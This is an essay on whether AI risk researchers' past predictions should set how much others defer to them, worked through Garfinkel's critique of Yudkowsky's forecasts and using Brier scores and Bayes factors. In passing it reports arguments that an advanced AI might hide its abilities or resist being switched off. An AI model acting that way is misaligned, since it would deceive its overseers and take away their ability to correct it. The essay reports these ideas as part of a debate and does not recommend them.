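# Using AI Risk Researchers' Past Predictions to Decide How Far to Defer to Them

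## Deference, forecast scoring and the start of the 2022 dispute

Researchers who study AI risk ask whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some put the chance at a few per cent, while others think extinction is close to certain. The arguments fill thousands of pages, and in 2022 they concerned machines that nobody had yet built. A student choosing a career or a donor choosing a charity is unlikely to work through them all, so most people rely at least partly on other people's judgement. Since 2022, people have disputed how to choose whom to rely on, and in particular whether a thinker's past predictions should determine how much weight their present views get.

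The dispute started in the spring of 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers never intended) was almost certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally called the Singularity Institute. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher and one of his critics, writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are the two people most responsible for spreading concern about it. Because of this standing, many people had to decide how much weight to give his claim.

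### Why newcomers defer

To defer is to adopt another person's view instead of keeping or forming one's own. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. A patient may accept a diagnosis because the doctor is better placed to know, which Cotton-Barratt calls epistemic deferring. An office manager who puts up a fire alarm because the law requires one is deferring to authority, and can do so while privately thinking the alarm pointless. Large projects depend on deference to authority because a thousand programmers will never agree on every design choice. The dispute over Yudkowsky was about epistemic deferring, since nobody was obliged to obey him. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky had often warned people against deferring too much. The two kinds of deference can be hard to separate in practice. Someone who joins an organisation and works on its leaders' assumptions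 may come to believe them without ever deciding to.

Deferring also comes in degrees. A person's deference weight is the share of influence that their view gets over someone else's beliefs or decisions, and the simplest way to apply it is a weighted average:

new credence = w × (their credence) + (1 − w) × (one's own credence)

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. If a reader's own credence that AI ends humanity is 5%, and the reader gives a deference weight (w) of one fifth to someone whose credence is 99%, the combined credence is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 24%. Fairly modest trust in one very confident person has raised the reader's estimate nearly fivefold. Few people do this calculation explicitly, but it shows how the choice of whom to trust, and how much, can matter more than the reader's own reasoning.

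Newcomers to AI risk have reason to defer because they have not yet had time to check anything themselves. Garfinkel wanted people to defer less to Yudkowsky, but still thought it reasonable for a beginner to take the view of a respected, long-serving researcher into account. Deference is also partly a habit among effective altruists, who held much of the discussion and whose movement tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, traces this habit partly to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities full-time so that ordinary donors don't have to. Joey reports frequent conversations with highly involved members who were still taking other people's word on which cause to work on and what career to follow.

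It is doubtful that the habit carries over from charity evaluation to AI. Cotton-Barratt recommends deferring early on when learning a subject with agreed measures of progress, but deliberately leaves out subjects without them, including the choice between causes. AI risk in 2022 looked much more like a subject without such measures. Deference also makes opinions easy to overcount. If ten people hold a view because they each heard it from an eleventh, an outsider who doesn't know this will count eleven independent opinions instead of one.

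One partial remedy is to distinguish a person's independent impression from their all-things-considered belief. Michael Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what a person would believe if they made no adjustment for other people's disagreement. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold the view. An all-things-considered belief does make the adjustment. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *independent impression*, Gregory Lewis had earlier drawn the same distinction in a post about epistemic modesty, between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Someone might therefore consistently say, "my own reasoning puts this at 60%, but enough sensible people disagree that I act as if it were 20%." Anyone who wants to defer to that person, or score their predictions, needs to know which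 number they have been publishing.

### Scoring a forecaster

Before deferring to someone, it helps to know how good their probabilities are. The usual standard is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, those they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and so on. A single event is almost no evidence of calibration, because a 90% forecast should fail one time in ten. Good calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

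In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that rewards both calibration and daring. For a single yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across all their questions. Suppose a forecaster says 90% and the event fails to happen. The score is 0.9², or 0.81. A more cautious colleague who said 50% gets 0.25. Had the event happened, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the cautious one 0.25 again. So one confident miss looks terrible, and yet a forecaster who says 90% every time and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09, far better than a person who never leaves 50%.

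The formula is also useful because exaggerating gives a forecaster a worse expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If they say 90% to sound more impressive, their expected score worsens to 0.25.

A Brier score grades one person. Someone dividing trust between two people can use a Bayes factor instead, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the two gave to what actually happened:

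new ratio of weights = old ratio of weights × (A's probability for the outcome ÷ B's probability for the outcome)

If a reader starts out trusting A and B equally, each has a weight of 1. A gives an event a 90% chance, B gives it 50%, and it does not happen. A gave the actual outcome 10% and B gave it 50%, so the factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one fifth. The weights go from 1:1 to 1:5, and A's share of the reader's trust falls from 50% to about 17%. If the event had happened, the factor would have been 1.8 and A's share would have risen to only 64%, so a confident forecaster can lose much more trust by being wrong than they can gain by being right. When two people give the same probability, the factor is 1 and their relative weights stay the same, even if the outcome surprises everyone.

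Both formulas need numbers, but most of what AI risk researchers had said about the future by 2022 was informal. An informal prediction is a claim in prose with no probability, deadline or resolution rules. A scored forecast attaches a dated probability to a question whose resolution rules everybody accepts beforehand; the public website Metaculus collects and scores thousands of them. Some claims fell in between. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, expected world output to double over some four-year stretch before it first doubled within a single year. This claim can be tested, and Christiano put the probability of the opposite outcome at about one in three. However, it has no deadline, so it could remain unresolved for decades.

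Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction, the one people most wanted to check, was even harder to learn from, because if it came true, no one would be left to adjust their trust in him. Anyone who wanted evidence about his judgement had to look at his other predictions.

### From takeoff speeds to June 2022

The argument that led to the 2022 dispute went back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog about how advanced AI would arrive. Hanson expected it to arrive gradually, over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected what he called FOOM, a sudden, local rise in one system's ability as it improved itself. By 2021 Christiano had taken over arguing the gradualist side. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky responded live to Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then debated directly. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November.

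*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a readable account of the exchange and explains why the speed matters. A slow takeoff gives warning, so researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and governments have time to act. A fast one gives little warning, so somebody must have the whole theory of how to make AI safe ready in advance. Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because a somewhat worse version of any useful thing usually comes first, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself should precede AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than putting bigger wings on an earlier one. He added that regulation, or an AI hiding its abilities, could keep steady progress from showing up in economic figures until it was too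 late.

The two men drew on historical analogies that supported opposite conclusions, which helps explain why the discussion shifted from whose argument was better to who had been right before. Yudkowsky was among those who made past predictions a credential. When Christiano offered to bet on AI timelines, Yudkowsky replied that history had treated him better than Hanson since their 2008 debate. He also suggested that Christiano could start building a reputation by making bold predictions about the next five years.

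On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted the essay known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (the problem of getting a powerful AI to want what its makers want) and was not going to try very hard either. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he said people should aim to help the species die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity in the log odds of survival, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p) for a chance of survival p, and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds about one bit, as does raising it from a third to a half. Much of the purpose was to give a reason to keep working that did not depend on hope, since on this scale work can be useful even when it leaves the overall chance of survival close to zero.

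The essay's April Fools' Day date confused some readers. A MIRI colleague, writing with Yudkowsky's approval, explained that the title and a closing passage presenting the essay as an April Fools' prank were jokes but the pessimism was real. The colleague added that not all MIRI staff shared it. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey the year before, and their estimates of the risk ran from 66% to 98%. This small sample is enough to show that a newcomer who deferred to "MIRI" could reach a different estimate from one who deferred to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave no exact figure in the essay beyond a rhetorical 0% for survival, so the "99%" in later arguments was other people's shorthand.

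In May the dispute turned to forecasting. DeepMind had released Gato, a single AI system that could play games and handle language, and forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates for a weak form of artificial general intelligence much earlier, in one case from 2034 to 2026. Yudkowsky mocked them for taking so long to predict something he considered foreseeable. On 20 May, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) objected that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasts to compare with theirs. Christiano commented on the post, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published a year-by-year scenario of AI progress up to 2026 and would later become a much-cited forecaster. Kokotajlo thought Jotto999 had overstated what Yudkowsky claimed, but agreed that Yudkowsky had barely any track record.

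Early in June Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave his reasons for expecting the worst. Two responses appeared on 19 June. Garfinkel, who had written most of his after "Death with Dignity", used a selection of Yudkowsky's failed predictions to argue that he deserved no more deference than any other smart person who had thought about AI risk at length. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, assessed the claims themselves, accepting many and calling Yudkowsky's confidence in others unjustified. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed deference in general under Garfinkel's post.

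### What depended on the number

Ngo thought Garfinkel was judging a pioneer by the wrong standard. Garfinkel answered that the community had long since agreed to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know "whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%". His own estimate for this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

He worried that people who adopted the higher figure might neglect other dangers, or become anxious and cut off from those around them. He also worried that a movement that looked irrational or cultish would struggle to recruit and keep good people. His evidence for the harm was anecdotal, and reactions to "Death with Dignity" were mixed. One commenter wrote that the essay had brought them to tears, while another said it had helped finally convince them to try to solve alignment.

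The effect on money is easier to calculate. Shah used biosecurity, which includes preventing engineered pandemics, as an example. If AI is going to kill everyone regardless, preventing an extinction-level pandemic saves nobody in the long run, so the value of that work is proportional to the chance that humanity survives AI. Biosecurity keeps 95% of its value if the risk from AI is 5%, but only 1% if the risk is 99%. A funder who moved from the first estimate to the second would divide the field's value by 95. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was closer to 99.99%, which would leave biosecurity with 1/10,000 of its value. Career advice could change just as much. Shah's other examples included what a newcomer should read first, and whether people should work on technical alignment at all or try to build a culture of secrecy inside AI companies.

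Ngo objected more to borrowing one number on its own than to the arithmetic. As Ngo understood him, Yudkowsky also thought extra money could do very little about AI. A funder who adopted his estimate of the danger but not his estimate of what money could achieve would be acting on a view Yudkowsky did not hold.

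## The case for discounting a thinker whose past predictions failed

Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* centers on six examples, the earliest from 1999, in which he thought Yudkowsky had been wrong or far too sure. He took them as evidence that Yudkowsky's record on technological risk is "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tends to state dramatic views with too much confidence. He concluded that people estimating the risk from AI should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to "anyone else who is smart" and has studied the question for a long time.

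This limits Yudkowsky's weight but does not reduce it to nothing. Suppose a newcomer consults Yudkowsky, who puts the risk at 99%, and twelve other researchers, who all put it at 10%. Giving all thirteen the same weight produces an estimate of about 17%. Giving Yudkowsky half of the total weight produces about 55%. Garfinkel argued for something like the lower figure, and perhaps a little less, because he also wanted readers to allow for an upward bias in Yudkowsky's estimates. He didn't think a plain average was ideal either, because some researchers deserve more weight than others, and people who choose to study AI risk may have been unusually worried about it to begin with.

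Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky's long experience and pioneering role were good reasons to give his views extra weight, so the examples of his past predictions had to be bad enough to offset those reasons. Garfinkel considered only two of the examples fairly clear-cut.

### Two forecasts with dates

The oldest example comes from an essay that Yudkowsky wrote mostly at 17 and last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. In it he discussed molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, then expected it in about 2013, and Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky considered deliberate misuse virtually certain and thought the technology could destroy the planet, so he wanted a superintelligent AI to arrive first. As Garfinkel understood the history, this was much of the reason for founding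 the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build an advanced AI itself.

Molecular nanotechnology had not arrived by 2010, so the date was wrong. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, commenting under Garfinkel's post, agreed that this was fair evidence of a tendency to expect technologies too early. But he did not agree that the fear itself had been a mistake, since machines that can build arbitrary structures can build weapons, and some people would use them. Yudkowsky had also put a date on the technology, not on the extinction, and a "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" could mean that somebody would misuse it, not that everybody would die. The engineering forecast failed, but nobody has been able to test the claim about what the machines would do.

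Another commenter doubted that survival could count against a prediction of extinction, since nobody would be around to observe the other outcome. Someone replied with a story about two prisoners. One is sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. After twelve hours (720 minutes), it has not gone off. If it were such a bomb, the chance of this would be 1 in 2⁷²⁰, so the other prisoner should conclude that it isn't one. The commenter conceded the point but remained uneasy about the incentives, since someone who predicts extinction can only lose credit.

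The other clear-cut example dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would overtake human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His earlier calculations help explain the date. In *Nanotechnology*, a mailing-list post from November 1996, he had put the singularity, the moment when smarter-than-human machines take over their own improvement, at about 2025. Computers at the time performed about 10¹² operations a second and he assumed the brain performed 10¹⁷, so computers had to become 100,000 times faster. At one doubling every eighteen months, that would take about 25 years, until 2021. The computers would then do the research themselves, and each doubling of their speed would halve the wait for the next one, from eighteen months to nine, then to four and a half, and so on. These waits add up to three years, after which computing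 power would in theory become infinite.

By early 2001 he had cut one of the inputs, his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence, by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued in another mailing-list post, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, that the brain's components run at only about 200 cycles a second, and that hardware that slow needs enormous parallel power even for a simple job like running a spreadsheet. This change alone brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years on the 1996 arithmetic, to between 2005 and 2010.

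MIRI never built such a system, and the range Yudkowsky gave ended in 2020. Garfinkel also cited the institute's early technical projects as evidence of overconfidence. The 2001 documentation for Flare, a new programming language, promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically handle. In about 2005, Yudkowsky thought the successor to his published theory, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", might let a very small group of brilliant programmers build the AI. Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly read most of this work, and he judged it on the basis that nobody seemed to have built anything significant on it.

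The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, replied that almost no effort went into Flare. He also thought deep learning's success was not a fair reason to count the theory as a failure. As Gwern remembered it, Yudkowsky had never said that other methods couldn't work, only that they would be very dangerous when they did. Bensinger didn't blame a 21-year-old for trying, but thought that expecting the institute's first untested idea to succeed was a real failure of reasoning.

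Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the 2001 forecast was hardly confident, because Yudkowsky had called it "only a guess". Habryka read the range of dates as a 70% interval, and a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% intervals miss three times in ten. Some of the other dates from this period were targets rather than forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it, and proposed a target of 2010, with 2005 preferable. A missed target is better evidence about a person's plans than about their forecasting. However, the sentence that Garfinkel quoted did state when the AI would probably arrive, so it still belongs on the list as a hedged forecast that missed.

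### Four claims still in dispute

The remaining examples are more recent and harder to score. One is the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky defended against Hanson. He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team has a few deep insights, writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and sets off an intelligence explosion without needing much computing power. Garfinkel dated this to the 2008 debate, but the page he cited is from the transcript of an in-person debate in 2011, included in the book that collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange. Yudkowsky was therefore still describing this scenario in his early thirties, so nobody can dismiss it as a teenager's prediction.

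Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were too weak for such an extreme scenario. One was that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and another was that a fairly small change in brain architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel answered that a human-level system might well need fewer than ten million lines of code and still need vast computing power to train. AI has in fact developed with vast computing power and data, and Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky had guessed too low on this. The same low guess had helped bring the 2001 date forward, so these two examples partly repeat one mistake. The sudden advance Yudkowsky predicted has not happened, but he gave no deadline for it, and in 2022 Habryka and Bensinger both still expected it. People have argued at length about who did better in the debate overall.

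Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had given too much weight to the early arguments for AI risk. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had too many gaps to support this estimate. In particular, they assumed a very fast takeoff. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky had listed rapid gains in capability among his premises, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) devotes two chapters to the subject before discussing what an AI would want. Habryka agreed that the arguments assumed a takeoff of less than about ten years, but he thought it mattered little whether it took a week or a year. He put the chance of doom above 50% himself, so he thought Yudkowsky had, if anything, been underconfident.

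No event has shown either of them to be wrong, and a 50% credence can't be proved wrong in the way a predicted date can. Garfinkel acknowledged this, and told readers who found his criticisms of the arguments unfair to disregard the example. As outside evidence, he cited a survey in which most researchers gave less weight to the classic fast-takeoff catastrophe than they had when they entered the field. Gwern replied that the weight might have fallen only because other catastrophes now looked more likely, and that hardly anybody had taken the scenario seriously when Yudkowsky started writing about it.

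The example about coherence arguments depends on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between gambles. Suppose the agent can compare any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two more technical conditions called continuity and independence. Then it is possible to assign each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

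expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of the outcome beside it. An agent that breaks the conditions can lose things for nothing. Take someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. Holding an apple, they will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back.

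Yudkowsky opened an introductory talk on AI risk in 2016 with an argument of this kind. Shah had already criticised one version of it, which he spelled out again in reply to Garfinkel. In that version, a very intelligent AI will avoid such losses better than people do, so it will look to us as if it is maximising a utility function. An agent that maximises almost anything has a use for more resources and a reason to resist being switched off, so it will be dangerous. But the theorem puts no limits on what the utility function rewards. A machine that only follows a fixed list of instructions is maximising a function that equals 1 if it follows the list and 0 otherwise. That machine satisfies every condition of the theorem but has no reason to take over the world.

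Garfinkel thought this criticism was correct and counted the talk as another argument that Yudkowsky had overrated. Shah pointed out a better version of the argument. He argued that people will build AIs to achieve difficult things, that this probably requires separate beliefs and goals, and that AIs with bad goals will be dangerous. He found this version more convincing, though much less so than Yudkowsky apparently did. He thought most listeners to the 2016 talk would come away with the faulty version, as he once had from similar rhetoric, but that a speaker who had the better version in mind might have given the same talk by compressing it too much. Habryka said he had spent more than five hours looking into the question and had not found Yudkowsky or anyone else at MIRI defending the faulty version. The example therefore depends on what Yudkowsky meant. It also isn't a prediction, and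 it is the weakest of the six.

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly come to terms with his failed predictions. Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, but as Garfinkel remembered it, he was mostly explaining why he had taken so long to see that AI was dangerous. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had written 20,000 words about his mistakes, under titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", and asked which error was missing. Habryka found a later passage about the predicted dates for nanotechnology and AI, which he read as a plain admission that Yudkowsky had been wrong and had not yet learned to think in probabilities. He added that it made no sense to demand a similar admission about takeoff or coherence, since Yudkowsky still believed he was right about both. But Garfinkel had wanted more than an admission. He wanted an account of how those failures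 had changed the way Yudkowsky forecast extinction from AI, and nobody in the discussion produced one.

### Which claims belong on the list

The forecasts that had clearly failed were more than twenty years old by 2022, and the newer claims had not clearly failed. Garfinkel thought this was hard to avoid, because predictions about transformative technology take so long to resolve. Still, his best evidence came from forecasts the thinker had made when he was very young.

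Habryka, who grew up in Germany and was still at school at 19, compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's old high-school essay. At school he had himself believed that nuclear power stations were quite likely to explode in any given year, and that a US surveillance state would bring down the economy. Another commenter pointed out that 20 is a normal age for a third-year university student, and that effective altruists took plenty of people that age seriously. Garfinkel's main answer was that Yudkowsky had done much more than write an essay. It is very unusual for someone that young to decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it and devote years to the problem. The old belief also closely resembled the new one, since both were confident predictions of near-term doom that few other people shared.

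Bensinger accepted that this was unusual but thought it reflected well on Yudkowsky. He considered it worse to hold strange beliefs with equal confidence and do nothing about them, as plenty of teenagers do. His point bears on Yudkowsky's character more than on his accuracy. A person can deserve admiration for acting on a belief they held with far too much confidence, but someone deciding how much to trust that person's probability estimates needs to know about the overconfidence.

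Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Habryka thought the two clear misses should therefore count for little. Others replied that forecasters can disown an old opinion but can't remove a bad prediction from their record, and that if Yudkowsky gets to do this then so does everyone else. Someone who withdraws a forecast for 2010 in 2003 deserves some credit for changing their mind before the outcome was known, whereas withdrawing it in 2011 only acknowledges that it failed. Garfinkel could not establish when Yudkowsky gave up the nanotechnology forecast. Habryka's better argument was that someone who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, which is true, but it requires evidence that the later forecasts came from a better method.

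Garfinkel openly called his examples cherry-picked, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose a writer makes 200 predictions, each with 90% confidence. If the writer is calibrated, about 20 will fail. If the writer is overconfident and only 60% come true, about 80 will fail. A critic who goes looking for six failures will find them in both cases, so finding them hardly helps to tell a calibrated writer from an overconfident one. Knowing how many predictions the critic passed over would help. One commenter made the same point with the example of Alice, whom everyone thinks extremely moral. An investigator hired to find her bad deeds will find some, and if there are fewer than expected, people should think better of her.

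Garfinkel agreed that cherry-picking is normally bad practice, but he thought it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already enormously respected and often drew attention to his successful predictions, so readers had seen those and not the failures. That is a good reason to publish the failures, but how much they should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who believed that Yudkowsky understood the future better than anyone alive should trust him less after reading about Flare, while a reader who already thought him brilliant and overconfident would learn very little from it.

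Habryka was sure he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Someone replied that this would be a good idea if done politely, but nobody in the discussion attempted it. Garfinkel later allowed that such a post might be possible. He had already noted that Hanson praised CYC, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts, which now looks like a dead end. The examples can support the claim that Yudkowsky's record is mixed, but without similar reviews of other people's records they can't support Garfinkel's conclusion, which was about how Yudkowsky ranks against the other people a newcomer might defer to.

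It is also unclear which of Yudkowsky's credences to score. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky always reports the credences his own reasoning gives him, while more cautious researchers adjust theirs towards everyone else's before reporting them. If so, Yudkowsky would look worse calibrated even if his private reasoning were as good as theirs.

Garfinkel expected that a complete list would leave a better impression, and the comments suggest what might be on it, mainly that Yudkowsky warned about AI when almost nobody else did. Garfinkel agreed that this was important and thought he should perhaps have emphasised it more, but it is hard to score because the catastrophe has neither happened nor been ruled out. So far, all that has come true is that other people now agree with Yudkowsky. Garfinkel compared this to somebody in 2020 who gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After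 Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. That person had noticed something important and was probably still overconfident. Another commenter added that a person with a general bias towards expecting doom would be quite likely to discover a neglected source of it, so the discovery is only weak evidence against the bias.

A complete list of past predictions might also include apparent failures that count in the thinker's favour. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. A critic quoted this as an obvious failure. Kokotajlo replied that the AI date was a good prediction for its time. He guessed that Yudkowsky would have given about a 15% chance of AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030, while even the smarter sceptics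 of 1999 would have given about 1%. If AGI does arrive in those years, these guesses imply a Bayes factor of 15 in Yudkowsky's favour, which would make the AI date one of his best forecasts, even though the nanotechnology forecast in the same sentence was one of his worst.

Some of Yudkowsky's misses were in the opposite direction from the ones Garfinkel chose, with progress coming sooner than he expected. According to Bensinger, in about 2010 to 2014 Yudkowsky probably had longer AI timelines than most effective altruists who worried about AI, and he thought computers would take longer to master Go than the researcher Carl Shulman expected. Bensinger also thought Yudkowsky deserved to lose credit for failing to foresee the success of deep learning, which Shane Legg and Dario Amodei had anticipated better. These misses fit someone who is often surprised by AI better than someone who always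 expects things too soon.

### What Garfinkel took back

After several days of argument, Garfinkel posted a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. Some years earlier, he explained, he had read many old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to understand the field's history. His impression was that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that these beliefs had turned out wrong or overconfident. Yet he kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good. "Death with Dignity" finally prompted him to write, because he thought readers were moved more by who had written it than by any new argument.

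He picked the first examples that came to mind and meant to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's work. He then realised he couldn't defend this, because the category was vague and his sample was very likely biased. A proper survey would have taken more time than he wanted to spend, so he dropped the claim and labelled the examples as cherry-picked. In hindsight, he thought he should have told readers all this from the start. Habryka noticed that the comment still referred to "each stage" of Yudkowsky's career, and objected that the only two examples he found convincing came from the same very early stage.

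Garfinkel's larger concession was that readers could fairly regard his central thesis as under-supported. He had listed reasons for giving Yudkowsky extra weight and reasons for giving him less, and had said that they roughly balanced, but he had done little to weigh them against each other. In a second version, he would either argue for the thesis properly or present the post only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are. He would also qualify the coherence example or leave it out, and he would narrow his claim about takeoff to say that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast one.

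Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. He also rejected the idea that Yudkowsky's influence was itself a reason to defer to him. If Yudkowsky had written everything but published none of it, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, he would have had no effect on the world, but his beliefs would be just as accurate. Somebody replied that publishing was evidence too, because it showed that Yudkowsky had judged these ideas worth spreading and had been right. Ngo and Garfinkel differed most on whether a thinker should get extra deference for having an idea first.

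The remaining evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the original one. Two forecasts Yudkowsky made in his early twenties or earlier were wrong, and until at least his early thirties he greatly underestimated how much computing power AI would need. This justifies lowering his probabilities somewhat, especially those about dates. It doesn't settle whether he deserves more or less trust than other researchers, because nobody has compiled their records in the same way.

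### Errors outside AI

A thinker's views on other subjects can provide more evidence about their judgement. A commenter on Garfinkel's post looked for such evidence in quantum mechanics. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the many-worlds interpretation, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event really occurs, was obviously correct. The physicist and computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked much of Yudkowsky's writing on the subject but thought he was too sure. A former professional physicist then replied that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions as he had, including in areas where the physics literature was a mess. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was wrong to compare many-worlds to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun, but did not count the matter as part of a track record because nothing had happened since 2008 to show who was right.

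In August 2023 a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog took this approach much further in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. The blogger had been a devoted reader of Yudkowsky about two years earlier, and complained in the subtitle about people who are consistently wrong and "become deferred to on everything". The argument began with the blogger's own experience of finding Yudkowsky persuasive on unfamiliar subjects, such as quantum physics, while he seemed confident and badly mistaken on almost every subject the blogger knew. The blogger thought it reasonable to suspect that he was just as unreliable on the unfamiliar ones.

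The post's first main example was Yudkowsky's treatment of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without any experience, which some philosophers use to argue that consciousness is not physical. The other two were functional decision theory, an account of rational choice he developed with colleagues, and his view that animals are not conscious. Readers who knew these fields mostly agreed that he had been overconfident, but not all agreed that he had been wrong. One, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, called his view about animals an extreme minority position but said that not every serious expert rejects it. Another thought the zombies example mainly showed that Yudkowsky misreads his opponents, and agreed with him on decision theory.

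A harsher critic complained that checking the post would take more than four hours, and that an "egregious" error should be something like getting China's population wrong by a factor of ten. The blogger had no such example, but another commenter offered something closer. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky claimed that reading economics blogs let him spot a disastrous policy at the Bank of Japan, and that Japan's economy went from shrinking to growing at 2.3% once the bank changed course. Anyone can check the growth claim against Japan's national accounts, which isn't possible for a dispute about whether zombies are conceivable.

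The 2023 post therefore adds something to Garfinkel's case, but less than its title suggests. Disagreeing with most philosophers is not a failed prediction, and being wrong about philosophical zombies would be little evidence about how fast AI will improve. The post's evidence of overconfidence is more relevant. If someone regularly calls questions obvious that well-informed people find hard, a reader has reason to discount that person's 99% confidence on other hard questions too. Within days of publication, the blogger rewrote much of the post because its tone was "not ideal".

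### The record in reviews of the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book became a bestseller and brought Yudkowsky's old forecasts to a much larger audience. Truthdig's review, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, opened with his predictions of a singularity in 2021 (later moved to 2025), nanotechnology that would kill everyone by 2010, and a superintelligence from his own team in about 2008 or 2010.

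Each item has a basis in the texts but has lost its qualifications. The reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky "confidently" announced the singularity in 1996. In his November post that year, Yudkowsky did tell his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years, but he then described the arguments he had just given as "totally implausible". On nanotechnology, he gave a date for the arrival of the machines, not for everyone's death. His forecast for his own team came with a range that ran to 2020. Garfinkel had quoted the nanotechnology essay at length and given Yudkowsky's age when he finished it, but three years later the essay was reduced to a single item in a list of failed prophecies.

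The Truthdig reviewer agreed with the book's central claim that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone by default, but thought nobody was close to building one. The reviewer's main disagreements with Yudkowsky and Soares were over whether anybody could ever control such a machine, and over their hope that humanity's descendants will be something other than human. Decades of wrong predictions about timing give a reader some reason to doubt that the danger is near, but they have no bearing on either of those disagreements.

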